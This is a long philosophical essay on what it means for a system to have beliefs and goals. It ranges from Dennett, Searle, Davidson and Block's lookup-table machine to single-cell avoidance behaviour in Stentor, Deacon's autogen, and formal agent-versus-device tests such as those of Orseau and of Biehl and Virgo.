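In *True Believers*, Dennett separates two claims that he thinks Fodor's supporters confuse. The first, which he considers beyond doubt, is that people's behaviour has a pattern we can describe in terms of belief and desire. The second is that a matching pattern of sentences in the brain produces the pattern in behaviour. He expects some version of the second claim to prove correct, because a finite brain can learn new words and theories almost without limit, and a language is our only model of a system that could do this. But he thinks the claim remains open to evidence.

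*Real Patterns* describes how behaviour could look orderly without such sentences. We can produce bars by printing them sharply and adding errors, but we can also start with blurred bars and repeatedly recolour small groups of neighbouring dots to match the majority in each group. This creates sharp edges that weren't there before. Dennett suggests that putting thoughts into words similarly makes our beliefs seem more definite than the brain states behind them.

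Chess programs that learn for themselves may fall somewhere in between. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported detecting human chess concepts, such as king safety, in the neural network of the program AlphaZero, although nobody had taught it them. This suggests that a system can represent such concepts without anything that looks like a sentence. But Fodor requires that a representation cause the program's moves, and detecting a concept in the network does not show that it does.

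### Churchland: a better vocabulary

The philosopher Paul Churchland agrees with Dennett that talk of beliefs and desires predicts behaviour remarkably well. But he expects neuroscientists to find a far better description of what people do, and thinks we should then conclude that beliefs don't exist, as chemists did with phlogiston.

For a chess program, a better description than the intentional one already exists. A programmer with access to the scores doesn't need to say that the computer took the queen out of greed, because she can see that it gave 9 points for the capture and none for checkmate. The scores also explain mistakes that someone using the intentional stance could only treat as noise.

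Dennett replies that more accurate predictions take longer to make. He imagines two people betting on how a noisy series of dots will continue. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes fewer. Jones may still win more money, because he can place far more bets in the same time. The woman at the chessboard is in a similar position, since she can't run the whole program in her head before each move.

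This shows that we would have good reason to keep talking about beliefs, but Churchland could accept that. Engineers still use Newton's laws, which Dennett himself cites as a convenient oversimplification, even though Einstein's are more accurate. Dennett's stronger argument is about the Martians, because it concerns patterns that a more detailed description would leave out. But nobody can settle in advance whether neuroscientists will find a general description that captures those patterns better, as Dennett admits.

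### Searle: borrowed meaning

In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle objects that running a program can never be enough for understanding. He imagines himself in a room with a rulebook in English for handling Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes out excellent answers. He behaves like a Chinese speaker but understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer following the same rules wouldn't understand any either, and that any meaning its symbols have comes from the people who program and use it.

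Searle could run a chess program in the same way without knowing it was about chess. He might produce a series of numbers that someone outside reads as "rook to d8". On his view, the computer doesn't want to win, just as a pocket calculator doesn't want to find the right total.

Many critics reply that the whole system understands, even though the man in the room doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, which would make him the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. Hofstadter, who included Searle's paper in *The Mind's I* with a critical commentary, thinks the story misleads us by drawing attention to a person doing low-level work at an unrealistically slow pace. In Hofstadter's terms, Searle's question is like asking an ant whether it understands the colony's conversation. That is a fair reason not to trust our first reaction to the room, but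 it doesn't show that the system understands.

Searle's argument may be weaker for chess than for Chinese. The word for "horse" has to be connected in some way with horses, but the rules of chess largely settle what counts as a bishop. Anything that starts in the right place and moves in the right way can be a bishop, whether it is made of wood or exists only in a computer's memory. So the program's record of the board depends less on its users for its meaning than a page of Chinese does.

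In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett questions whether a computer really cares about winning, and says that all real goals ultimately come from the situation of a living thing that has to protect itself. He insists that the intentional stance works whether or not a system's goals are real in this sense. But if so, predicting a system successfully does not by itself show that its goals are genuine, which is hard to reconcile with his 1981 claim that predictability is all there is to being a believer. Elsewhere, Dennett argued that human purposes are derived too, because natural selection shaped our brains to serve the spread of genes. This reduces the contrast between people and computers, but people still have needs of their own that a chess program lacks.

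### Davidson: one event, two vocabularies

The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) defended a different way of combining the two descriptions in "Mental Events" (1970). He argued from three premises:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, as when a decision causes an arm to move.
2. Wherever one event causes another, some strict law covers the two events under some description.
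3. There are no strict laws that connect mental descriptions with physical ones.

If a decision causes a movement, a strict law must cover both events, and by the third premise that law can't be about decisions. So the decision must also have a physical description, which makes it a physical event. Davidson called this view anomalous monism. It is monism because every event is physical, and anomalous because no strict laws govern events under their mental descriptions.

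To see why Davidson accepted the third premise, suppose the chess computer takes the queen instead of giving checkmate. We could say that it overlooked the checkmate, or that it cares more about capturing pieces than about winning. To decide, we would look for the interpretation that makes the most sense of all its moves. Physicists don't have to interpret electrons as behaving reasonably, so Davidson saw no prospect of strict laws connecting the two vocabularies.

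The chess program is an imperfect test of this argument because an engineer can write down exactly which pattern of voltages stands for a rook on d1, at least for one undamaged machine. Davidson also thought that only creatures with a language have beliefs, so he would not have counted a chess program as a believer. Critics including Kim have objected that if strict laws involve only physical properties, the fact that an event was a decision seems to make no difference to what it causes. This brings back the exclusion problem in a new form.

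Davidson and Dennett disagree about what it means when two interpreters attribute different beliefs to the same person. Davidson compares the two interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which use different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks the interpretations can also differ in what they predict. One observer might say that a chess program loves to attack but often miscalculates, and another that it plays for safety but sometimes panics. The two observers would predict different moves in some positions, yet over thousands of games they might be right equally often. In that case, Dennett says, both patterns are real, and there may be no further fact about which beliefs the system has.

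This is harder to accept for a program than for a person, because we can read the program. If it awards a large bonus for moves near the enemy king, the first observer seems to be right. But the program may contain nothing that favours either account, as Cummins's explanations of the early queen moves show.

### Block's giant table

Under Dennett's test, systems with very different mechanisms can have the same beliefs. Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2* outlines one of his examples, in which Ruth's design is copied from that of a person called Mary, while Sally behaves the same way but has a different design. Dennett counts all three as the same intentional system. In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that is an extreme case of such a difference in design.

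In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines a team of programmers who list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are sensible. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine searches the list for a conversation that begins with the exact exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine can respond sensibly to anything a person types, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of all its replies, including any clever puns.

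Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. He claims only that at least one kind of mechanism, a simple search through stored answers, is not intelligent however good the answers are. He thinks it would be chauvinistic to deny intelligence to Martians because their minds were organised differently from ours.

In a similar chess trick, someone plays two grandmasters at once, White against one and Black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves in the game against the other. He plays brilliantly in both games without understanding either. Real chess programs also use tables. For endings with at most seven pieces on the board, programmers have stored the result of perfect play in every position, so a program can play these endings perfectly with little more than lookups.

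A table for conversation would be impossibly large. Block cites an estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Even if only 10¹⁵ of these make sense, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the observable universe. Block replies that he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence just is the capacity to respond sensibly, anything with that capacity would have to be intelligent, including machines that nobody could build.

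Dennett suggested also requiring that the system produce its sensible responses without the amount of searching growing exponentially. Block pointed out that this condition concedes his main point, because it concerns what happens inside the system. He also thought it might exclude people, since our own methods may only postpone such growth long enough to be useful. *Behaviorism and psychologism* defends the opposite view, that the machine's linguistic behaviour counts against it, not its internal processes. The table does have some outward limits, such as being unable to discuss today's news unless someone updates it. But an intelligent person cut off from the world couldn't discuss it either, so this limit alone doesn't show a lack of intelligence.

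The test in *Real Patterns* suggests a better account of what is wrong with the table. The machine's conversation has a pattern that can be described briefly, such as "it answers like a well-read aunt". But the machine doesn't use that pattern. It stores every conversation separately, like someone who records a picture of five bars by listing all 900 dots. A person can answer a question she has never heard by using what she knows about many other things. We could therefore require that a believer's mechanism use the patterns that make its behaviour predictable. This requirement is weaker than Fodor's, since it doesn't demand sentences in the head, but it demands more than predictable behaviour and so gives up part of what Dennett claimed in 1981.

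### Where Dennett and Hofstadter differ

Dennett and Hofstadter both think that the laws of physics determine what the parts of a system do, and that higher-level patterns are real enough to explain behaviour. But Dennett starts with an observer who is trying to predict a system, and asks which description works. He leaves it to scientists to discover how the system behaves so sensibly. Hofstadter starts with the parts and asks how layers of organisation could produce something that it makes sense to describe in terms of beliefs and aims.

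For Dennett, the ant colony Aunt Hillary would have beliefs if attributing them gave us good predictions that we couldn't get more simply. Hofstadter instead explains how ants could form teams, and teams form symbols that respond to the world. His account gives a reason to deny that Block's machine thinks, because the machine has no active symbols that trigger one another. But he doesn't say how many layers a system needs, or how we could recognise a symbol in a system we hadn't designed. Dennett gives us a way to test a description of a system's beliefs, but he has to add something about the mechanism to rule out beliefs in Block's machine.

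In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter predicted that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence. He thought playing that well would depend on the same rich organisation as the rest of human thought. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a computer that could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching about 200 million positions per second. Hofstadter had by then concluded that a machine can play excellent chess without deep thought, just as an aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings.

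On Dennett's account, Deep Blue could be an intentional system without thinking deeply. Kasparov had every reason to treat it as an opponent that wanted to win. Hofstadter's mistake shows that we can't safely infer a particular kind of inner organisation from success at one task. This is also a reason for caution about Dennett's test when a system acts only in a narrow setting. An animal that keeps failing to catch its food will die, but Deep Blue's survival didn't depend on winning.

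## A hunting cell: purpose located in the organism

An amoeba is a single cell that crawls by pushing out parts of its body. When it hunts a paramecium, another single-celled creature, it follows chemical traces, flows around its prey and digests it. After watching amoebas pursue food, the American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings wrote in 1906 that if they were large enough for us to meet every day, we would attribute hunger and desire to them, as we do to dogs, and that this would help us predict their behavior.

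Some philosophers of biology think an amoeba's goals belong to the amoeba, not to an observer or a designer. They don't mean it has beliefs. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda treats agency as the capacity to pursue goals of one's own, and assumes this does not require a mind.

### A cell with several ways to avoid an irritant

*Stentor roeseli* is a trumpet-shaped cell that lives in ponds and is just visible to the naked eye. It anchors itself to debris and beats tiny hairs called cilia to draw food into its mouth. Jennings reported that when he squirted carmine powder at it, the cell first bent away, then changed the beat of its cilia, then contracted onto its anchor, and finally let go and swam off. In 1967 two psychologists failed to reproduce this, and other researchers stopped trusting his account. But the psychologists had used a related species that much prefers swimming to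 staying anchored.

Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, repeated the experiment with the right species. Carmine rarely had an effect, so they used plastic beads two thousandths of a millimetre wide, released in pulses from a glass needle near the cell. They made 57 videos over 18 days of experiments. Few cells went through the whole series, and individuals varied widely, but the milder responses tended to come first.

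| Pattern | Cells that showed it | Standard deviations above the expected 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted before detaching | 44 of 44 | 6.6 |
| Bent or changed the beat of their cilia before detaching | 30 of 44 | 2.4 |
| Bent or changed the beat of their cilia before first contracting | 40 of 44 | 5.4 |

If each pattern has a 50% chance of occurring, the expected number is 22, with a standard deviation of √44/2, or about 3.3. The 50% baseline is fair for the last row, where either response could have come first. It is more arbitrary for the first two rows, because a cell might contract or bend more than half the time for reasons unrelated to detaching.

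The choice between staying and leaving looked random. After each contraction, about half of the cells still attached let go, however many times they had contracted before, so about (½)ᵏ remained after k contractions. But this calculation included only cells that eventually detached. One of the others contracted 20 times after a single pulse without letting go. With a 50% chance of letting go after each contraction, that would happen about once in a million tries, so the 50% chance probably doesn't apply to every cell.

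Dexter and colleagues interpret the series as a form of decision-making, in which the cell changes its response to a repeated stimulus. But they timed the pulses by watching each cell, and they acknowledge that sodium azide, a toxic preservative in the bead mixture, may have built up. A cell exposed to a growing dose of poison might respond more strongly without keeping track of what it has already tried. *Plant intelligence dux* cites the study as evidence that *Stentor* learns by trial and error and constructs "intentional behaviour", but the experiment doesn't support this, and Dexter and colleagues distinguish what they saw from the standard kinds of learning.

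### One goal, many mechanisms

A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns left when the gazelle turns left. An amoeba follows a paramecium in much the same way, and a neutrophil, a type of white blood cell, follows bacteria. A description of the cheetah's muscles and nerves doesn't explain how the other two turn, since they have neither. Fulda argues that we can explain all three turns by the hunter's goal, since each had to turn left to catch its prey.

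Explaining an organism's action by its goal also implies what the organism would have done under other conditions. If the goal had required a different action, the organism would normally have taken that action instead. If it had had a different goal, it would have done whatever that goal required. A researcher can test the first claim by changing the circumstances while the goal stays the same, and the second by changing the goal. The goal also provides a standard for judging the action, so a left turn can be a mistake if the prey went right.

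Biologists can also answer many of these questions by studying mechanisms. A biologist who knows how an amoeba's chemical sensors steer it can work out that it would have turned right if the paramecium had gone right. Fulda's stronger point is that no mechanism specific to amoebas explains what amoebas and cheetahs have in common.

Fulda compares this with viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flow. Water, milk and honey are made of different molecules, but physicists can describe how all three flow without mentioning the molecules. The comparison shows that a concept can be scientifically respectable without being defined in terms of parts. However, physicists can explain why most molecular details don't affect the flow. We also need an explanation of why such different bodies all hunt, and the obvious one is that each belongs to an organism that has to obtain food or fight infection. That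 raises the question of how a mechanism could have a goal of its own.

### Juarrero: wholes that constrain their parts

The philosopher Alicia Juarrero's answer relies on constraints, which change how likely a part is to do one thing rather than another. In *Dynamics in Action*, Juarrero (2000) distinguishes two kinds. A context-free constraint makes some outcomes more likely regardless of what else happens, as loading a die does. A context-sensitive constraint makes one outcome depend on another. In English, for example, the letter u is fairly uncommon but almost certain after a q.

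Her account of action builds on this distinction:

1. A flow of energy can connect parts that were independent. If someone heats a thin layer of water strongly enough from below, its molecules suddenly start to circulate together in hexagonal cells.
2. The new pattern constrains the parts. A molecule in one of these cells is more likely to move with the current than against it.
3. Constraints can also create possibilities. Rules about which sounds can follow which let people say far more than they could with unconnected grunts.
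4. In a brain, connected neural activity can carry meaning and constrain what a person does. Once a woman intends to greet a friend, she is more likely to wave and less likely to turn away.
5. Behaviour counts as an action if a meaningful constraint of this kind starts it and guides it until she has done what she intended. An arm that rises in a muscle spasm doesn't meet this condition.

The fourth step is the hardest to justify, because hot water can form patterns that have no meaning. Juarrero cites artificial neural networks as evidence that a system's organisation can embody meaning, but this is disputed.

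The philosopher Mario Bunge objected to talk of wholes acting on parts, arguing that a level is a set of things, and therefore a concept, which cannot act on anything. Juarrero replies that he wrongly assumes every cause must push, like one billiard ball hitting another. She is right that a constraint can affect what happens without pushing, but this is downward causation only in the weak sense that applies to the domino computer.

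Juarrero compares the relation between part and whole to Hofstadter's strange loops, and agrees with him that it usually doesn't matter which neurons carry an intention. But Hofstadter holds that only organisation matters, so the material can be replaced, and he mostly means organisation inside the brain. Juarrero includes a person's history and surroundings in the system, so a copy of the brain alone would leave out part of it.

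Juarrero also cites Dennett with approval, but she tries to explain what makes an intentional description apt, while he asks whether it predicts behaviour. In an interview on the Brain Inspired podcast (*BI 174 Alicia Juarrero*), she suggests that everyday psychological terms stand for the constraints that hold a system's activity together.

Juarrero says even hurricanes are goal-directed, though without intentions, because they tend to preserve their overall form. Terrence Deacon, an anthropologist who studies the origins of life and mind, thinks this criterion attributes goals to too many things.

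### Deacon: processes that preserve their own conditions

A hurricane gets its energy from differences in temperature and humidity, but its winds help to even out those differences, so it uses up what keeps it going. In *Origins of biological teleology*, García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024) call such processes terminal. They reserve "targeted" for processes that do work to counter this tendency, for the benefit of some individual. Their simplest example is the autogen, an imaginary particle that resembles a virus but doesn't need a host.

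1. Two catalysts, molecules that speed up reactions without being consumed, help to make each other. The first converts a raw material into the second. The second converts another raw material into the first, and also produces a by-product.
2. Molecules of the by-product fit together into a closed shell.
3. Neither process would last long alone. The catalysts would drift apart, and the growing shell would run out of molecules.
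4. Together, each provides what the other needs. The reactions supply material for the shell, and the shell keeps the catalysts close to each other. Shells also grow fastest where the reactions are fastest, so they tend to enclose the catalysts.
5. The reactions stop inside the closed shell. If it breaks open where there are more raw materials, they start again and rebuild it.

After enough cycles of damage and repair, none of the original molecules may be left. But the two processes still depend on each other, and García-Valdecasas and Deacon regard this mutual dependence as both the autogen's self and the thing that benefits from the repair.

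Hofstadter could accept much of this, since the form survives a complete change of material. But Deacon also requires that the form help to preserve itself physically. A computer could simulate every stage of the cycle, but repairing the simulated shell would not help preserve the computer. The simulation would have only its makers' purposes, as a thermostat does on Deacon's account. Dennett, by contrast, is willing to credit a thermostat with something like simple beliefs without requiring that it maintain itself.

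The autogen is still a thought experiment, although its inventors describe it in enough detail that chemists could try to make one. Each of its steps is ordinary chemistry. A broken salt crystal also regrows in a saturated solution, and nobody thinks it does so on purpose. Unlike the crystal, the autogen produces the material for its own repair, but it is not obvious that this gives it a purpose. García-Valdecasas and Deacon also credit it with a kind of memory and an ability to discriminate between being intact and being broken. They insist that these terms are more than metaphors, but a mousetrap that is either set or sprung could also pass a loose enough test for discrimination.

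The philosopher Philip Clayton doubts that any theory built from thermodynamics could explain the mind. Haag (2006), in *Between Physicalism and Mentalism*, replies that Clayton gives no convincing reason why it couldn't, and no better explanation of how minds have effects. But Haag acknowledges that Deacon had not yet extended his analysis to consciousness.

### Parts that produce one another

In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described a living thing as a network of processes that produces itself, which they called autopoiesis. They thought that purposes belonged only to an observer's description of the network. More recent philosophers, notably Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, took up the idea of self-production but located purposes in the organism. Their organisational account, which Fulda sets out in order to criticise it, runs roughly as follows:

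1. Some parts of a cell guide its processes without being used up in them. A membrane, for example, keeps enzymes together.
2. These parts wear out, so other processes have to rebuild them.
3. In a living cell, the parts that guide processes depend on one another. Enzymes help to make the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough to work. Moreno and Mossio call this "closure of constraints".
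4. Some of these parts control the cell's dealings with its surroundings. A bacterium's flagellum, a rotating tail, moves it towards food, and the food provides the material and energy to maintain the flagellum. This is agency in its simplest form.
5. The goal is the survival of the whole, and each part has to contribute to it. A flagellum that stops turning is failing at its job.

Selected-effects accounts locate purpose in a trait's evolutionary history, but on an account that locates it in the organism, a bacterium that formed by chance would have goals immediately.

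If engineers replaced every part of an amoeba with a durable plastic part that played the same role in the hunt, the plastic amoeba would still chase paramecia, but it would no longer need food to rebuild itself. On the organisational account, it would have lost its goals. Dennett's test would give the same result as before, because it depends only on how well we can predict behaviour. Hofstadter could object that the engineers had changed how the parts were organised to rebuild one another, as well as the material, though the organisation that matters most to him is that of symbols triggering one another.

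There are two main objections to the organisational account. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, argues that self-production is too easy to achieve, because some non-living sets of chemicals that catalyse one another's production meet the definition of autopoiesis. Fulda objects that many goals have little to do with survival. An animal that fails to catch an insect has failed at something, even though it doesn't usually die as a result. Some goals even work against survival. A male redback spider often somersaults into the female's jaws while mating, and she eats him.

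Fulda defines agency by what organisms do and uses the organisational account only to explain how they are able to do it. This solves the problem of the spider, but a guided missile also changes course when its target does, so it passes the same behavioural tests as the cheetah. Fulda says that a missile's goals come from its designers, while an organism's are its own. Behaviour alone seems unable to reveal that difference, so Fulda may still need the organisational account to define agency.

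### Is it only feedback?

A sceptic can accept all these mechanisms and say that the three accounts merely give feedback a grander name. Biologists already explain some flexible behaviour in cells without mentioning goals. A paramecium stuck in a narrow tube may try one movement after another. *Attempts to retreat from a dead-ended long capillary by backward swimming* notes that equations first developed for squid nerves can describe the voltage changes in the paramecium's membrane. *Engineering Basal Cognition* presents minimal genetic circuits for habituation, in which a response to a repeated stimulus fades.

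A simple model could produce *Stentor*'s behaviour too. Suppose each pulse of beads adds one unit of some chemical inside the cell, and half the total disappears before the next pulse. The level after each pulse is then 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on. If the cell bends when the level passes 0.9, changes the beat of its cilia at 1.4 and contracts at 1.7, it responds in the order Jennings described. An even chance of letting go after each contraction produces the rest of the pattern. Nobody knows whether *Stentor* works like this. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* notes that the mechanisms behind such behaviour in single cells are generally still unclear.

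Defenders of agency can reply that the model doesn't explain why the thresholds come in that order. Dexter and colleagues suggest that a cell loses more by leaving a good feeding site than by responding in other ways, so it makes sense to try the other responses first. But the sceptic can accept this explanation too, because natural selection could have favoured cells with thresholds in that order.

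### What evidence would help

An experiment could test whether *Stentor* takes account of the results of its own actions. Researchers would pair cells and give both the same beads at the same times. The beads would stop for both if the first cell bent, whatever the second did. The threshold model predicts that the two will behave alike, since they receive the same dose. If the first cell came to rely on bending and the second moved on to other responses, this would be good evidence that a cell can register which of its actions work. A sceptic could fit a more complicated feedback model to this result, but it would have to keep track of actions and their results, which is much closer to what we ordinarily mean by pursuing a goal.

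In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that the bacterium *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food. We can predict this if we know its receptors, but we will get it wrong if we know only that it seeks nourishment. Fulda can call the behaviour an error, like a person's taste for saccharin, but the more exceptions we can predict only from the mechanism, the less the goal explains. It would favour Fulda if different species met an obstacle that was new to all of them and each found its own way round it to food, because we could have predicted this success from their shared goal but not from any single mechanism.

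Mueller, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus*, report that an amoeba's movements can depend on events it anticipates. An internal rhythm that falls into step with regular events could make a cell respond in advance without any aim, even though expecting an event might seem to take more than feedback. In 2008, physicists in Japan used such rhythms to explain similar behaviour in a slime mould.

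*Making mind matter with irruption theory* (2023) proposes a stricter test, the Participation Criterion. If an end plays a part in a bodily process, we should in principle be able to distinguish that process from one without an end by unpredictable changes in variability that physiology can't explain. *Stentor*'s coin-toss choice isn't enough to pass, because random chemical events inside the cell could produce it. Fulda would have reason to reject the test. Fulda accepts that physical events have only physical causes, and an amoeba could have goals in Fulda's sense even if physiology explained everything it did.

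The evidence may also favour agency in some biological processes but not in others. Fulda finds it in development as well as in behaviour, because a growing embryo can reach its normal form despite disturbances. Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, argues that organisms can really cause their own actions, but that little empirical evidence supports the literal claim that they purposively control their own development.

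## A thermostat and a mouse: mathematical tests for goals

A thermostat switches the heating on when a room gets too cold and off when it is warm enough. We can explain this by how its switch works, or by saying that it tries to keep the room at 20 degrees. People who disagree about whether a thermostat or an amoeba really has a goal seldom say exactly what would settle the question. Since 2018, several research groups have tried to answer it by calculation, mostly starting from Dennett's idea that a system has goals if treating it as a rational agent is a good way to predict it. No definition is generally accepted. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, still treats finding precise definitions of goals and beliefs as a task for mathematicians, and expects agency to come in degrees, from a thermostat that pursues a temperature to a chess engine that plans many moves ahead.

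### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of predicting a system's behaviour. A device model directly specifies the system's response to each input. An agent model predicts that the system will usually do whatever best achieves a given goal. The observer assigns weights to many models of each kind, then checks how probable they made the observed behaviour.

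Let x be the system's inputs and y its outputs. M_d(y|x) is the weighted average of the probabilities that the device models gave to those outputs, and M_g(y|x) is the same average for the agent models. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

P(agent) = M_g(y|x) ÷ (M_g(y|x) + M_d(y|x)).

One way to set the weights is to halve a model's weight for each extra bit needed to write it down, so simpler models count for more.

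Orseau and colleagues informally discuss three of Dennett's examples. A stone that "wants to reach the ground" could get there by many paths, so this goal doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. Newton's laws predict the parabola directly, so M_d is much larger than M_g and the probability that the stone is an agent is close to zero. The Go-playing network in DeepMind's program AlphaGo can choose good moves without searching ahead. It only reacts to the board position, but describing it as a device means listing millions of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short, so the probability that it is an agent is close to one.

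The thermostat falls in between. "If the room is colder than the setting, start heating" is about as long as "keep the room close to the setting". If the two descriptions are equally long and equally accurate, the formula gives a probability of ½ that the thermostat is an agent. If the agent description were ten bits longer, the odds would be 1,024 to 1 against, and the observer's choice of language could easily make a ten-bit difference. Watching the thermostat for longer wouldn't help, because both descriptions predict the same behaviour.

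Orseau and colleagues tested the formula on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. In their device models, each move depends on the triangle's last move and whatever is in front of it. In their agent models, the triangle heads for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. The scores in this table are negative natural logarithms of probability, so a lower score means a better prediction.

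| The triangle's path | Device models | Agent models | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
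| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

The direct path to the magenta balloon was about 940 times more probable under the agent models than under the device models. The detour to the blue balloon also counted as agent-like, because a simple reactive system would have been unlikely to reach it at all.

Some of these results depend heavily on which models the observer included. For the fifth path, Orseau and colleagues used agent models that could change goals. With agent models whose goal was fixed, the agent score was 92.1, and the triangle would have counted as a device. An agent model with the goal of avoiding walls might have done better on the fourth path, but none was included. Because the test assumes that everything is either a device or an agent, it gave the random path a 92% probability of coming from a device, even though neither kind of model predicted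 it well.

Including more models doesn't remove the problem. If the device models include every possible computer program, they also include programs that take a goal and work out the best action. An agent description can then never be much shorter than the best device description, since the difference is at most the length of such a program. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising device models for the time they take to run. But agent models aren't penalised for the time needed to calculate the best action, so almost everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, the team proposes a heavier penalty on complicated goals. These adjustments are sensible, but an observer who made different ones could reach a different verdict on the same thermostat.

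### Beliefs in a counter

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether we can consistently interpret a system's physical states as beliefs, rather than comparing predictions. They assume we already know how the system works inside, which they admit is a strong assumption. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which an agent can't see everything that matters. It specifies the hidden facts, how they produce the signals the agent receives, the available actions and the reward each action brings.

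An interpretation assigns each physical state of the system a belief, meaning a set of probabilities for the hidden facts. It must pass two tests. When a signal changes the state, the new state's belief must be the one Bayes' rule would produce from the old belief and the signal. And in every state, the system must take the best action for someone with that belief.

A simple robot can illustrate both tests. Cheese is behind either the left or the right door. At each step the robot's sensor gives the signal "left" or "right", and the robot points at a door. A counter inside the robot starts at 0, goes up by one for each "left" and down by one for each "right". The robot points left if the counter is at 0 or above, and right otherwise. This is a complete mechanistic description of the robot.

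In the intentional description, the robot wants to point at the door with the cheese and believes its signals are correct 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each "left" should multiply the odds that the cheese is on the left by 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. We therefore interpret a counter at n as a belief that the odds are 4ⁿ to 1.

| Counter | Odds that the cheese is on the left | Probability | Robot points |
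|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 to 4 | 20% | Right |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | Left |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | Left |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 94% | Left |

The interpretation passes both tests because every change in the counter matches a correct change of belief, and the robot always points at the likelier door (at 0, either door is equally good). If the counter jammed at 3, the interpretation would fail, because another "left" should strengthen the belief but would leave the counter unchanged. Biehl and Virgo accept only exact updating, so their definition excludes systems that reason approximately, probably including every animal.

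Their example comes from a decision problem that Edward Sondik published in 1978. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as its confidence that a hidden condition holds. If the state is 0.5, one input moves it to 0.648 and the other moves it to 0.12, as Bayes' rule requires for that problem.

The beliefs have to be consistent but needn't be correct. If someone took away the cheese and fed the robot random signals, the same interpretation would still pass the test, and the robot would be wrong about its surroundings. This makes sense, since a person can also reason well from false assumptions.

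A harder problem is that the robot has many consistent interpretations. We could also say that it believes its signals are correct 60% of the time. Each "left" then multiplies the odds by 1.5, and a counter at 2 stands for 69% confidence instead of 94%. This interpretation also passes both tests, and nothing in the counter or the pointing favours either figure. We could narrow the range with a robot that also opened a door, but only when its counter reached 2. If the loss from opening the wrong door were nine times the gain from opening the correct one, opening would be worthwhile only above 90% confidence, and the 60% interpretation would fail. Adding abilities to a system can therefore reduce the number of ways to interpret it, as the extra connections do for Dennett's thermostat.

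### Every system has a reading

McGregor, timorl and Virgo develop this point in two papers about behaviour seen from outside. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2025) stresses that a mechanistic description and a description by goals and beliefs explain the same behaviour in different ways, and that neither makes the other false. To describe a system by goals and beliefs, an observer invents an environment in which the system may succeed at each step, though it may be unable to tell when it does. The description is permissible if no other behaviour would give a greater chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

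Every system has at least one permissible description, because the observer can invent an environment where success is certain whatever the system does, which makes any behaviour optimal. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues mention a similar result from machine learning, where a reward that is always zero is consistent with any behaviour.

We could try to exclude such empty goals by requiring that the system's behaviour be the only optimal one. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that a system meets this stricter requirement for some invented environment if and only if it is deterministic. For any deterministic system, an observer can invent an environment in which any departure from the system's behaviour would make success impossible. A broken thermostat that always gives the same output would then count as a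 perfect agent that believes any other output would make it fail.

McGregor and colleagues conclude that agents' behaviour may have no feature by which we could recognise them as agents, and present this as a challenge to Orseau's test. Orseau and colleagues could reply that a goal that amounts to a full list of the system's actions is very long, so the test would give it very little weight. This reply seems good and resembles Dennett's reason for not crediting a lectern with a desire to stay where it is. But it relies on a preference for simple descriptions that isn't part of the theorem. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their theory can be used to determine which descriptions are consistent, but not which of those is better.

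They suspect that limits on memory or reasoning might help with this. In the puzzle of the absent-minded driver, a man comes to two identical junctions and can't remember at the second whether he has already passed the first. If he turns at the first he never gets home, if he turns at the second he does, and if he drives past both he has a one in four chance. Always turning therefore never gets him home, and never turning gets him home a quarter of the time. His best policy is to drive on with probability ⅔ at each junction, which gets him home ⅔ × ⅓ + (⅔)² × ¼, or a third of the time. His random choices would look like a flaw if we didn't know about his limited memory, but once we do, they fit the single goal of getting home.

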